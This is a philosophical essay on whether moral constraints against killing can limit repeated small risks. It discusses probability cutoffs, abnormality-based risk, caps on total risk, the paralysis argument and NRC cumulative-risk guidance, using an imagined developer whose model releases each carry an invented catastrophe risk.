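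The obvious remedy is to group outcomes that involve the same harm. Smith answers with a pile containing ten poisoned pills, the first of which would kill one person, the second two, the third three, and so on. Because the harms differ, the outcomes stay separate and each falls below the cutoff. The remedy therefore implies that handing over a pill is wrong when any of the ten would kill one person, but permissible when nine of them would kill more.

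Alternatively, we could always divide the possibilities as finely as we can, on the grounds that a more detailed description leaves less out, but then the calculation would give no answer. Each harmless pill would also be a separate possibility with the same 1 in 10 million chance, so every possible result of handing over a pill would fall below the cutoff and be ignored.

Lee-Stronach anticipated this problem and suggested ignoring an outcome only if it is very unlikely compared with the most likely outcome of the same act. If you list each of the 10 million pills separately, they are all equally likely, so you can't ignore any of them. But if you list the ten poisoned pills separately and group all the painkillers into one outcome, that outcome is almost certain. Each poisoned pill is then nearly 10 million times less likely, so you can ignore all ten again. The calculation no longer breaks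 down, but its result still depends on how you list the outcomes.

Smith's example of a quarantine ward shows how someone can overlook a large risk in this way. A person who spends an hour there without protection has an 80% chance of catching a disease, but the chance of catching it in any one second is only about 1 in 4,500. A visitor who ignored chances that small could dismiss the risk in each of the hour's 3,600 seconds, even though he will probably leave infected.

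A developer could do the same with a list of possible accidents. Suppose a release carries a 2% risk of catastrophe, split evenly among a hundred possible faults, so that each contributes 0.02% (the figures are invented). If the developer ignores any risk below 0.05%, it leaves out the entire 2%, even if every figure is accurate.

### Measuring risk by what would need explaining

An agent can always evade a probability cutoff for ignoring risks by dividing a risk into parts that fall below it. Smith concludes that we should measure negligible risks differently. On what he calls the normic account, the risk of an outcome depends on how abnormal it would be, meaning how much special explanation it would need if it happened.

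Smith introduced this idea into the debate about rights by comparing two ways of endangering a neighbour. In one, a man makes toast, which has a tiny chance of starting a fatal fire. In the other, he picks a revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. With six chambers in each gun, the chance of killing the neighbour is 1 in 600,000, and with enough guns it would be lower than the risk from the toaster. Yet no amount of fun could justify pulling the trigger, and a bystander could use force to stop the man from doing so, but not to stop him from making toast.

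Smith argues that intention doesn't explain this, even though endangering someone looks like the whole point of Russian roulette. He imagines that the man's toaster is broken and someone offers him a slice of toast if he will play the game on his neighbour. As before, the man wants only the toast, but what he does is hardly better than playing for fun. Tenenbaum similarly says he is such a bad shot that a passenger in his car may be in more danger than someone he fires at from ten metres, but only the shooting counts as endangering anybody.

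Smith argues that the cases differ because a death from the toaster would call for an explanation. We would ask whether the wiring was faulty, why the fire spread, and why nobody raised the alarm. If the revolver goes off, there is nothing to explain, because the bullet had to be somewhere and that chamber was as normal a place for it as any other. Similarly, winning lottery numbers of 10, 7, 13, 8, 25 and 19 need no explanation, however unlikely they were.

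Smith ranks possible outcomes by their abnormality, with 0 for the normal results of an act and higher numbers for results that would need more explanation. A low number therefore means a high risk. If ab(X) is the abnormality of X, the rule for combining two outcomes is

ab(X or Y) = the smaller of ab(X) and ab(Y)

The reason is that "X or Y" can come true only through X or through Y, so explaining it requires only explaining whichever is easier to explain. Smith applies the rule to groups of people, so a group's risk equals that of its most endangered member. If it would be highly abnormal for any given person downstream to be harmed, it would be equally abnormal for at least one of them to be harmed.

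Smith doesn't discuss a series of acts by one agent, but the rule applies there too, so long as doing one act doesn't make harm from another less abnormal. If a fatal accident on any one ambulance run has an abnormality of 5, then at least one fatal accident in 2,000 runs also has an abnormality of 5. A limit based on abnormality therefore permits the whole series whenever it permits each act, so agglomeration holds and the sequencing objection doesn't arise.

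The view also gives the right answers in the cases that made it hard to decide what counts as one act. The ambulance driver may work all year, but the man with 220 nearly empty guns may not fire even the first at Mary, because no explanation would be needed if that gun went off. We can reach both answers without knowing whether the acts belong together.

On this view, lottery-like dangers are therefore never negligible, however unlikely they are. If you pick a pill at random, you have to get one of them, and getting any one would need no more explanation than getting another, so they all have an abnormality of 0. You may not give your friend a pill from the pile even if only one in a billion is poisoned, no matter how you divide up the possibilities. The view should also forbid releasing the virus or destroying a random city, since chance also picks the victims in those cases.

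Smith tentatively suggests that a need for explanation matters so much to the person in danger because it affects responsibility. If the toaster burns down the neighbour's house and kills him, the death is due partly to a wiring fault or a gas leak that the man knew nothing about, whereas a death from the revolver is entirely the man's doing. This explains why we would blame the gunman more, but the neighbour might still prefer whichever risk is less likely to kill him.

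That preference leads to the main objection. A single pill from a pile of a billion is a hundred times less likely to kill your friend than the drive to the pharmacy, which carries a 1 in 10 million risk. Yet Smith's cutoff lets you ignore the danger from the drive but not the danger from the pill. He softens this by treating probability and abnormality as two legitimate measures of risk, so the pill can be safer by one measure and more dangerous by the other. He also leaves open whether an agent may calculate with the full probabilities instead of ignoring any risks, which would allow her to choose the pill over the drive.

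An outcome can also be probable and still count as abnormal, which creates a problem in the other direction. Smith returns to the river example and adds a high fence and penalties for trespassing, so that anyone harmed would have had to do something strange. He keeps the chance that somebody is harmed at about 63%, for instance by making contact with the water more dangerous. The man may now dump his chemical in the river without violating anyone's rights. Smith accepts this, and suggests that people who still think the river case is worse will have to rely on something other than a right against risk.

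It is hard to believe that repetition never matters. In a country with millions of drivers, a year without a fatal accident would be astonishing, and people would want an explanation. Under Smith's rule, that is the most normal kind of year, because no single accident is a normal result of a drive. He can say that each accident has its own explanation, and that a bad year is just a year with many accidents. But someone who knows that accidents will happen can't claim to be surprised by the total.

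Smith admits that allowing an agent to ignore a highly probable outcome is "troubling" and leaves the problem for another occasion. For now, he suggests a stricter cutoff when the stakes are high. He also mentions that people could have rights against both kinds of risk, so that either a high probability or a low abnormality would violate them. That would solve the river case if the limit covered the combined risk to everyone downstream, but a limit on combined probability would be open to the sequencing objection.

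### When the danger is the same for everyone

If any catastrophe the developer caused would kill everyone, the developer could not spread the risk over different people. The appeal to individual claims would therefore not justify any releases beyond the first ten.

An appeal to knowledge may fail at the first release, because the developer may not know that even this one is safe. The developer estimates that each release has a 0.1% chance of disaster, and people don't usually say they know their ticket will lose in a lottery with a thousand tickets. If knowledge also becomes harder to have as the stakes rise, as the llama example suggests, it should be hardest to have when everyone's life depends on it. The constraint may then forbid even one release. If the developer does know that each release is safe, it still doesn't know that the whole series is, just as the soldier knows about each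 target but not about the whole war.

The developer also can't treat its risk as too small to count. A 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people is eight million expected deaths per release. Even if a much lower chance looked negligible, the developer would still have to explain why it may ignore that chance fifty times in a row, and why it described the possible disasters one way rather than another.

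The normic account holds up best, because its rule for combining risks is the same whether they fall on different people or on the same ones. Its verdict depends on where the 0.1% risk comes from. If a catastrophe would require several well-tested safeguards to fail at once, and each failure would need explaining, then fifty releases are no more dangerous in Smith's sense than one. But if about 1 in 1,000 designs of this kind is lethal and no test can tell which, releasing such a model is like handing everyone a pill from the pile, and the account forbids every release, including the first.

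This is a useful question to ask a developer, and a probability alone doesn't answer it. But even with the good safeguards, the chance of catastrophe would reach about 50% after 700 releases, while the normic risk would not have changed. Nobody should be allowed to take a 50% chance of killing everyone just because the accident would require an explanation. So the developer still needs a limit on the total probability, whatever else it measures.

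## Capping total risk without forbidding everything

The most direct way to limit total risk is to give an agent one risk allowance for a whole series of acts. If the imagined developer were allowed a 1% total risk across all its releases, it would have to stop after ten. Huemer considers such a repair, which he attributes roughly to Patrick Hawley. The repair preserves agglomeration, because whether the developer may make one release would depend on how many others it makes.

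But nearly every act carries some risk, so an agent that has used up its allowance would be permitted to do almost nothing. A cap on total risk therefore brings back the paralysis objection.

### Three routes to paralysis

A limit of zero forbids nearly everything from the start. Any cap above zero avoids that problem, but an agent can still use it up. Suppose the ambulance driver has a lifetime cap of 1% and a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone on each run (invented figures, as before). She reaches the cap after 1,005 runs, or about six months of work. The cap then forbids her to answer another call or even drive to the shops. A 5% cap would last her about two and a half years.

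If an ambulance driver's risk allowance runs out while she is on the road, the cap forbids both driving home and abandoning the ambulance in traffic, because each carries some risk. An exception could let her take the safest option when every option exceeds the cap. Lee-Stronach points out that a limit that changes with the options is really a comparison between them. Anyone who wants a workable cap should probably accept such a comparison.

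The third route doesn't depend on a limit. In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) start from the distant effects of everyday acts. If you drive to the supermarket for milk, you slightly delay other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, so a different person may be born. That person will affect the timing of other conceptions, and the differences will spread. A typical American driver has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about 3 in 1,000 accidents are fatal. Over the centuries, drivers who exist because of your trip may kill hundreds or thousands of people. But you have equally good reason to expect the trip to prevent deaths, because other dangerous drivers will never be born.

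Someone who only counts lives can let these effects cancel out, but a defender of constraints can't, because she thinks the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the trip to rolling a pair of magic dice. A roll below the average saves a life, any other roll kills someone, and you win a dollar either way. They think defenders of constraints should refuse to roll, and so should refuse to drive. If you stay at home, people will still die in distant accidents, but you will have allowed those deaths instead of causing them. It seems to follow that you should do as little as possible.

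Raising the cap doesn't help, since one trip could use up any allowance short of certainty. Huemer's finite weights don't help either. If a killing counts 100 times as much as a death you fail to prevent, a trip that eventually causes a thousand deaths and prevents a thousand others still looks terrible.

James Lenman replies that effects nobody could foresee don't affect whether an act is permissible. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that "foreseeable" can't just mean "above some fixed probability". Suppose pressing a button might kill one person, with a probability just below the cutoff. If you learned that it might kill a million people with the same probability, you would have reason to reconsider pressing it. The example also counts against using one cap for every kind of harm, since a total risk that is tolerable for one death may be far too high for a million deaths.

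Other people's choices come between a driver's trip and the distant deaths it leads to, so perhaps she doesn't *do* the harm. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that an arms dealer shouldn't sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even if the dictator will otherwise buy them from a competitor. They also consider the suggestion that the causal chain is too tangled, and answer it by imagining a magician's box containing millions of unknown mechanisms. If you press its button and an audience member dies, as the magician warned, you have killed her, however the box works. But the dealer and the person who presses the button know what harm they will help to cause, while the driver knows only that whatever she does will change the distant future for better and worse.

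She might add that the trip makes nobody's prospects worse, since each person is as likely to gain from its distant effects as to lose. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with Frances Kamm's example of an ambulance that automatically runs over a pedestrian if this is necessary to save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in town might be safer with such an ambulance, but they think it would be wrong for the town to use it. The fact that many future victims would not have existed without the trip doesn't help her case much either, because for hundreds of years some of the people harmed would have existed anyway.

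They are less sure that the argument requires sitting still, because staying still can also kill. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone who can't breathe under your weight, you kill her by not moving. But they expect any alternative to be nearly as unappealing. To avoid paralysis, they suggest devoting your life to improving the long-run future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction, so that the good you aim at can justify the unforeseeable harm. This makes morality extremely demanding, and it permits driving out for milk only if the trip serves that purpose.

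A narrower idea of causation would be less drastic. In *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor says that his mother's schoolteacher didn't cause his birth, but his parents' marriage did. A cap on causing death needs some restriction of this kind, because otherwise it would leave an agent little to do. It could count only harm that the agent has specific reason to connect with the act, such as hitting a pedestrian, arming a dictator or killing someone with the dice. Knowing that every act has distant effects wouldn't be enough. MacAskill and Mogensen could fairly ask for a more precise restriction.

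### Courts and jurors

Even if a cap ignores distant effects, Huemer thinks it fails for any large institution. Suppose the total risk of punishing an innocent person may not exceed *t*, and courts punish a defendant only if the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of *t*. If *t* is 1%, a court must be more than 99.999% sure of guilt, which looks more than cautious enough.

But a large society holds millions of trials. If each conviction carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of error, the courts reach the 1% cap after 1,005 convictions. After a million, they have almost certainly punished at least one innocent person, and the expected number is ten. To stay under the cap for a million convictions, the chance of error in each would have to be below about 1 in 100 million. Huemer concludes that the cap would prohibit almost any criminal justice system in a large society, unless the standard of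 proof or the cap itself were absurdly high.

Huemer's second case shows what happens if we divide the total risk of a million convictions among jurors, which might seem fairer because no single person is responsible for them all. If each jury has to count the risks that all other juries have taken, the standard of proof rises towards certainty with every trial. If jurors count only their own risks, the standard depends on who is on the jury. One jury might need to be 95% sure of guilt, while another, which had already convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence, might need to be 99% sure. Members of the same jury could even need different standards, depending on the risks they had taken in earlier trials.

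This is unfair to defendants as well as awkward for jurors. If two defendants each have a 3% chance of being innocent, the first jury would convict and the second would have to acquit, even if the evidence was identical.

The court case is a good objection to any fixed cap on the chance of *at least one* wrongful punishment, because that chance approaches 100% as the number of trials grows. It doesn't count against a cap on the rate of error, such as one wrongful conviction in 10,000. A rate cap allows a country with twice as many trials to make twice as many mistakes. This seems reasonable if the country also has twice as many people to protect, though one would still have to justify the institution as a whole.

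A large country has a reason to accept more wrongful convictions than a small one, because more people share the risk. That reasoning doesn't apply to a catastrophe that would kill everyone. Doubling the number of releases nearly doubles the risk to each person without doubling the number of people who share it, so a developer with a long release schedule has no such reason to accept a higher chance of killing everyone.

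The juror case is a problem for caps that make an agent's treatment of one person depend on the risks it took with others. Defendants are entitled to a common standard, and the patient who calls the ambulance on its 1,006th run has as strong a claim to help as the first patient did. Nobody has such a claim to the developer's eleventh release, although some people may lose a large benefit without it. Courts can avoid the problem by fixing one standard of proof in advance, so that no juror has to track the total risk from their own verdicts.

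### What period or purpose should a cap cover?

The choice of cap greatly affects what an agent may do. In the table, the ambulance driver again has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing someone on each run, and the developer has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe with each release. All the figures are invented.

| Cap | Ambulance driver | Developer | Highest total risk over a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in a lifetime | 1,005 runs ever | 10 releases ever | 1% |
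| 1% a year | 1,005 runs a year | 10 releases a year | 63% |
| 0.1% a year | 100 runs a year | 1 release a year | 9.5% |
| 0.1% in the first year, then a tenth less each year | 100 runs in the first year, 90 in the second | 1 release, then none unless they become safer | Just under 1% |
| 1% per project | Depends on what counts as a project | 10 releases per project | No fixed maximum |
| 1 expected death per 1,000 lives saved | Any number of runs, if 1 in 50 saves a life | Any number of releases, if the benefits are large enough | No fixed maximum |

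Only the lifetime cap in the table gives an agent the whole allowance at once and never renews it. It suits a short programme better than a career. A company may outlive everyone who works there, so its lifetime has no natural end.

Yearly caps are less restrictive because they renew. But a risk of 0.1% a year becomes about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). An agent could also use one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January, so the cap should apply to any twelve months in a row.

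A shrinking allowance can keep the total risk bounded however long the agent continues. If the first year's allowance is *a* and each later allowance is *r* times the one before, the total can't exceed *a*/(1 − *r*). With *a* at 0.1% and *r* at 0.9, the limit is 1%. But the allowance has to shrink fast enough. If it were 0.1% in the first year, half of that in the second, a third in the third and so on, the total would pass 1% after about 13,000 years and approach certainty over time.

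A shrinking allowance would still eventually stop the ambulance driver from working, because her runs don't get safer as it shrinks. By the 45th year, even one run would exceed it. If every act carries at least some fixed risk, an agent can't keep acting forever and stay below a fixed cap on total risk, so it has to make its acts safer or eventually stop.

Project caps raise the problem of artificial splitting again, because an agent can start a new project whenever the old one uses up its allowance. Caps per unit of benefit avoid this and let a useful service grow. But a cap of one expected death per 1,000 lives saved is one of Huemer's finite weights, and it would let someone knowingly kill one person to save a thousand. Such a cap can still be very strict. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, each of the developer's releases carries eight million expected deaths and would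 have to save eight billion lives to meet the cap.

A renewable cap or a cap per unit of benefit makes more sense than a fixed cap on total risk for work that has to continue and whose accidents kill a few people at a time. Work that endangers everyone alive needs the fixed cap, even if the agent has to stop some useful work to stay within it.

### Using up the allowance and restoring it

Risks that did no harm should still count against a cap set for the whole programme. After nine safe releases, the developer might argue that it should get its allowance back, because those risks are over and hurt nobody. But if it restores the allowance after every safe release, it can go on to make all fifty, and it could have worked out in advance that this policy carried a 4.9% risk. This needn't mean counting a driver's recklessness at twenty against her at sixty, since her later driving wasn't part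 of any programme she was carrying out at twenty.

A safe record can still make the remaining allowance last longer if it is evidence that later releases are less risky than the developer first estimated. For example, a design flaw shared by all the releases would probably have appeared by now. The developer may then use a lower risk estimate for each remaining release, but it should still count the risks it has already taken.

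The cap should also count the risk an agent took given her evidence, whether or not the harm occurred. Suppose the ambulance driver kills a pedestrian through no fault of her own. The probability that her series of runs includes a death is now 100%, so a cap on that probability would forbid her to take another risk for as long as the cap lasted. Her run should count only as the 1 in 100,000 risk that she took. A drunk driver who happens to hurt no one would likewise have to count the whole risk of the journey.

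If the developer fixes a fault before a release, that release uses less of the allowance. If it withdraws a model that is already in use, it may deduct from the planned total the risk that the model would have posed from then on, but not the risk that people have already faced.

Reducing someone else's risk is harder to count as an offset. Suppose the developer pays for a vaccine programme that saves thousands of lives. If this restored its allowance, the developer would be allowed to endanger more people, and the constraint would become a calculation of lives saved minus lives lost. A defender of constraints would object, as in the magic dice example, that a chance of saving one person doesn't make up for a chance of killing another. An offset is easier to defend when it protects the same people from the danger the agent has created, but then it is closer to repairing the original risk than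 to earning permission for a new one.

### How nuclear regulators track small increases

Nuclear regulators face a practical version of this problem. Operators of American reactors often ask the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors, to approve changes to a plant's design or operation that slightly increase its risk. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), describes one acceptable way to judge these requests, though operators can use another method if they can justify it.

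The guide expresses risk as a frequency per reactor-year, meaning one reactor over one year. Its main measure is the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core:

- If a change adds less than 1 in a million per reactor-year, the NRC will consider it without requiring a calculation of the plant's total.
- If it adds between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000, the operator must reasonably show that the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000.
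- The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase.

A second set of figures, ten times lower, applies to accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before emergency measures can protect people nearby. A change must satisfy both sets and also preserve safety margins and several layers of protection.

If earlier changes weren't recorded, an operator could get around these guidelines by making many small changes. Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 and makes a hundred changes, each adding 0.9 in a million (invented figures). Every change falls in the lowest band, but together they raise the total to 14 in 100,000, above the guideline of 10 in 100,000.

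The NRC therefore wants the risk model for a new request to include the effects of past changes. Operators should separately report any changes submitted for approval that aren't yet in the model. If a request comes close to the guideline figures, they should also address the cumulative effect of earlier changes and the trend in the plant's risk. If there are signs that a plant's total risk is well above the guideline, the operator should look for ways to reduce it, even when the requested increase is very small. An earlier draft included the cumulative requirement in the basic principle, which said that proposed increases "and their cumulative effect" had to be small (quoted in NRC 1997).

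Operators may combine changes that raise risk with others that lower it, but the guide restricts such trades. They shouldn't offset an increase in risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam-generator tube, with a reduction in risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. The combined changes also shouldn't make an already significant type of accident more likely or create a significant new one.

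The regulations around the guide are changing. The NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026) describes a newer process for evaluating changes to nuclear facilities, and the NRC has proposed a wider revision of its reactor licensing rules.

### What a moral cap can borrow

The guide's most useful idea is to judge each increase in risk together with the total it adds to. A developer could do the same by keeping one risk model for its whole programme and updating it after every release. It would then have to justify both the small risk a new release adds and the programme's resulting total risk. The restriction on trades is also worth copying because it stops an agent from using improvements elsewhere to mask a serious new danger.

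The law requires "adequate protection" of the public regardless of economic cost, which makes it something like a constraint. The NRC wants reactors to be comfortably safer than that minimum, because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing. A developer with a 1% moral limit could similarly plan to stay well below it.

The NRC's figures don't transfer directly to a moral constraint against killing. They derive from a policy that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to the other risks the public faces, and someone who accepts the constraint may see no reason to start there. They are also less strict than a moral limit would be. The guide describes them as approximate and leaves the NRC discretion near the boundaries, so an absolutist can't use them to determine exactly when an act becomes forbidden.

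A limit per reactor-year doesn't cap the total risk. If a hundred reactors ran for sixty years, each exactly at the guideline figures, the chance of at least one damaged core would be about 45%, and of at least one large early release about 6%. A country may decide to accept this in return for electricity, since even a terrible accident would leave most people alive and able to close the other reactors. But if the developer's first accident would kill everyone, nobody would be left to tighten the limit afterwards.

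## Judging the plan or policy instead of the single act

A cap limits the total risk an agent may run, but the agent still has to decide what to do today. One way to do this is to apply the constraint to plans. A plan is a set of future acts that an agent intends or could adopt, and an act is permissible now if it belongs to a permissible plan. The same goes for a policy, which is a standing rule for how to act in a certain kind of situation, because anyone who adopts a policy can foresee roughly how often it will apply.

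On this approach, the imagined developer may make its first release as part of a plan for ten releases but not as part of a plan for fifty. The sequencing objection depends on each release being permitted separately, and on this approach none of them is.

### From plans to acts

The agent first lists the plans open to it, including plans to wait, to do less, or to stop if something goes wrong. It then works out the total risk and the benefits of each plan, and rules out any plan whose total risk is over the limit, however large the benefits. An act is permissible now if it is the first step of a remaining plan that the agent will follow.

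The table applies this to the developer, with a 1% limit on total risk. All the figures are invented, and the benefits are in arbitrary units.

| Plan | Total risk | Benefit | Within the limit? | First step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No releases | 0% | 0 | Yes | None |
| Five releases | 0.5% | 60 | Yes | Release a model |
| Ten releases | 0.9955% | 90 | Yes | Release a model |
| Fifty releases | 4.9% | 200 | No | Release a model |
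| A year of safety work that halves the risk, then twenty releases | 0.9953% | 140 | Yes | Start the safety work |

The plan for fifty releases has the largest benefit, but the limit excludes it. The developer may release a model today if it is really following the plan for five or for ten. The best of the remaining plans starts with a year of safety work. A developer that asked only whether the next release was safe enough would easily overlook this plan. Whether the developer has to choose it depends on how much good agents are morally required to do, which the constraint does not specify.

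A plan that responds to evidence can be much safer than one that doesn't. Suppose there is a 2% chance that all the developer's models share a flaw, and each release of a flawed model has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a catastrophe. Fifty releases then carry a total risk of 1.99%. But suppose each flawed release that doesn't cause a catastrophe has a 50% chance of producing an obvious warning sign. If the developer will stop at the first warning, it can plan to make all fifty releases at a total risk of 0.36%.

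The agent has to use the limit to rule out plans before it compares their benefits. Otherwise the limit would be just one more thing to weigh. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) proposes a similar order for single acts. The model, Filtered Maximization, first filters out acts on grounds of duty, then selects among the rest by the good they would do.

Totalling the risk may be harder than the table suggests. In *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks*, Burri (2022) imagines a pit bull owner in a country with one serious accident for every million hours of dog-walking. Many unmeasured facts about the dog and its walks affect the danger, so the owner can't turn the average for all dog owners into a figure for this dog. Burri concludes that moral principles about risk shouldn't refer to an individual agent's exact risk.

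An agent can still compare some plans without exact figures, since cutting a plan from ten releases to five never makes it more dangerous. But applying a limit of 1% requires an estimate of the plan's total risk. If the developer knows only that each release carries a risk between 0.05% and 0.3%, the limit could allow as many as twenty releases or as few as three. A developer that takes the constraint seriously will plan for three until it has a better estimate.

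### How risk changes what an agent does

The method assumes that a plan can be wrong even if each act in it would be fine alone. Tenenbaum defends this assumption, starting with single acts. He imagines a truck driver who could save days by cutting across farmland where children often play. The driver sits too high to see them, so he must not cross. In the school holidays, when more children are about, it would be absurd for him to think the extra risk might make crossing permissible. But he ought to cross at harvest time, when adults strictly keep the children away, if his truck is full of food for a famine.

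Tenenbaum thinks constraints apply to kinds of act, and that risk matters because it changes which kind of act the driver performs. In the holidays he would be endangering children to save time, while at harvest time he is taking food to hungry people across a field that he has good reason to think is empty. Tenenbaum thinks defenders of constraints should reject what he calls the multiplicative model, which explains these verdicts by multiplying the badness of killing a child by its probability and weighing the result against the good of delivering the food. He does agree that raising the risk can't make a wrong act right.

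The boundary between these kinds of act is vague. Suppose you are about to shoot an attacker when a bystander runs towards the line of fire, and you would very probably hit her. Aiming a millimetre to one side would slightly lower the chance of hitting her and still stop the attacker. Tenenbaum finds it hard to believe that a millimetre could make the shot permissible, but the multiplicative model implies that at some point a millimetre would.

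Someone could object that if no single millimetre matters, then no number of them does, so you may never shoot, no matter how far away the bystander is. Tenenbaum mentions two ways to avoid this conclusion. There may be a range of borderline shots that are neither definitely permissible nor definitely forbidden, or the verdict on a borderline shot may depend on which other shots are available. He admits that both have drawbacks, as does every theory of vague limits.

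He then extends the idea to series of acts, arguing that adopting a policy, or committing yourself to a series, is a further act with its own moral status. The office worker who brings his dog into a lift that his allergic colleague sometimes uses might, to use invented figures, have a 1 in 2 million chance of making her seriously ill on each ride. A hundred rides a year would carry a total risk of 0.005%. If he became the lift operator and made 46,000 rides a year with the dog, the risk would be about 2.3%.

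The operator must not have a policy of bringing his dog, but this doesn't rule out bringing it on any particular morning. If he usually leaves the dog at home and brings it in only rarely, he is in the same position as the office worker.

The example of the daily cyclist is meant to show that the same structure appears when only one person's interests are at stake. If each ride has a 1 in 50,000 chance of a serious accident, cycling to and from work for ten years carries a total risk of about 9%, while cycling once a month carries about 0.5% (again with invented figures). She can sensibly refuse the first risk and accept the second, although standard decision theory doesn't allow it.

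Sometimes the wrongness of a series does make each act in it wrong. Tenenbaum thinks this happens when doing the act once is pointless unless it is repeated. For example, if a project is useless until all its stages are finished, and the whole would be too dangerous, there is no good reason to start even the first stage. The cyclist's ride to a single concert is different, because she gets to the concert whether or not she ever cycles again.

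Tenenbaum suspects that thinking about repetition also explains why some single acts look reckless. Holding a baby out of a high window for some fresh air might be no more dangerous than taking a child white-water rafting. But a parent who ignored small risks like holding the baby out of the window would endanger the baby over and over. The danger of rafting is part of the activity and doesn't build up in the same way.

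His theory explains why a lift operator can't defend himself by justifying each ride separately, but it doesn't set a maximum number of rides. That hardly matters for someone who can leave the dog at home, but it matters a good deal for a developer that wants to do as much as the constraint allows, because a vague limit is easy to stretch.

### The self-torturer

It may still sound like a trick to say that a pattern can be wrong when none of its parts is. Philosophers have argued about a similar claim in the theory of rational choice since Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), which describes someone who agrees to wear a device that gives a constant electric shock. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's version, from *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, she receives $100,000 each time she turns the device up one setting. She can't feel the difference between one setting and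 the next, but she can never turn the device back down. If she keeps accepting, she will end up very rich and in so much pain that she would return all the money to be rid of it.

Each step seems worth taking, but taking them all is plainly a disaster. One response is that some of the steps must be bad trades. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggested letting the self-torturer try the settings in random order and describe each one. She might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and the next setting 96% of the time. That would be evidence of a difference in pain that she can't detect by comparing the two directly, and at some point the extra pain would outweigh the value of $100,000 to her.

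Tenenbaum and Raffman reply with a case that has no such tipping point. Suppose that each cigarette has the same small chance of starting a cancer, however many you have smoked before, and that you always enjoy them equally. The hundredth cigarette is then as worth smoking as the first. If your preferences stay the same, standard theory allows you only to smoke every cigarette you are offered or to smoke none. But it seems rational to smoke a few and then quit because you don't want to risk your life. The developer's fifty equally risky releases have this structure, so examining each one more closely won't show the developer where to stop.

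Their solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. You could take any given afternoon off and still finish the book, but if you took every afternoon off, you would never finish it. The project therefore requires you to work often enough without requiring you to work at any particular moment. It also permits you to work now, even when reading the newspaper would be more fun and reading one more article wouldn't harm the project. Similarly, the self-torturer wants a life reasonably free of pain. That project permits her to refuse the money at some point and requires her to do so before it is too late. If she turns the dial all the way up, she has acted irrationally, even though no single turn was irrational.

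The theory has to allow for people who face only one choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe Barry, who has a bad back and can earn $100,000 by having one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. Barry should take the money, even if he is already in as much pain as the self-torturer is at a setting where he ought to have stopped. Nobody will offer Barry another injection, so accepting this one doesn't threaten his hopes of a tolerable life.

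Not everyone thinks there are vague projects of this kind. A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), argues that our interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree, not vague, and that writers don't usually aim at a book that is vaguely good enough. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that the puzzle may be only an instance of the ancient puzzle about heaps, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Few people think that puzzle is a reason to revise the theory of rational choice. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, takes a position between these views. He holds that at every step, going on may satisfy the self-torturer's preferences better than stopping, yet sometimes not be what he ought to do.

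The self-torturer both suffers the pain and gets the money, so she can largely decide for herself how much pain is too much. The developer's risks endanger other people, so it can't decide how much danger is acceptable by consulting its own goals. The puzzle makes it more plausible that a series of acts can be wrong even when no single act is, but the limit has to come from what the developer owes the people it endangers.

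### Lazar on repeated risks

Most people allow some repeated risks even when they know that someone will eventually be hurt. Lazar, in *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, sets out three common judgements that are hard to hold together:

1. Saving a life matters more than preventing any number of headaches.
2. In a single choice, you may prevent enough headaches at the cost of a low enough risk of death.
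3. You may go on making such choices even though, over time, some of the people at risk will almost certainly die.

Lazar argues that we can keep all three if we assess risks both ex ante, before anyone knows the outcome, and ex post, given how things turn out. Ex ante, each person has a tiny chance of dying and a good chance of being spared a headache. Ex post, somebody has died so that others could be free of headaches. If we looked only at outcomes, we would forbid driving and much of medicine, while if we looked only at each person's prospects, we would permit the drive for running shoes that releases Tenenbaum's virus.

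The two perspectives differ most when a small risk to each of many people makes it nearly certain that a few will die. They differ much less when a catastrophe would kill everyone, because each person's risk of dying is then as high as the risk that anyone dies. Even if Lazar is right about headaches, people could object to the developer's programme from either perspective.

In the podcast *Ethics and Expectations*, Lazar also discusses choices that come one after another. In his example, a villain has set up a runaway trolley. If you do nothing, it kills whoever is at the end of the main track. If you pull a lever, chance decides whether it goes down a track where it stops or round a loop, where it kills whoever is there and returns, and you have to choose again.

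Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five people on the main track, nobody on the stopping track, and one new person on the loop each time. Pulling the lever sends the trolley round the loop 80% of the time. If you always pull, the expected number of deaths is four, so a rule of minimising expected deaths requires you to pull. But there is a 26% chance that at least six people will die on the loop, more than if you had never pulled the lever. After those six deaths, the rule still requires you to pull, because four more expected deaths are fewer than five.

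You may well feel that having killed six people should affect what you do next. But refusing to pull won't bring them back, and five more people will die. In *Anton's Game*, Lazar (2016) uses a repeated choice to raise questions about such sunk costs, about tiny probabilities, and about whether an agent should care specially about the harm she herself does. He argues that a simple expected-value approach has shortcomings as an account of how defenders of constraints should decide.

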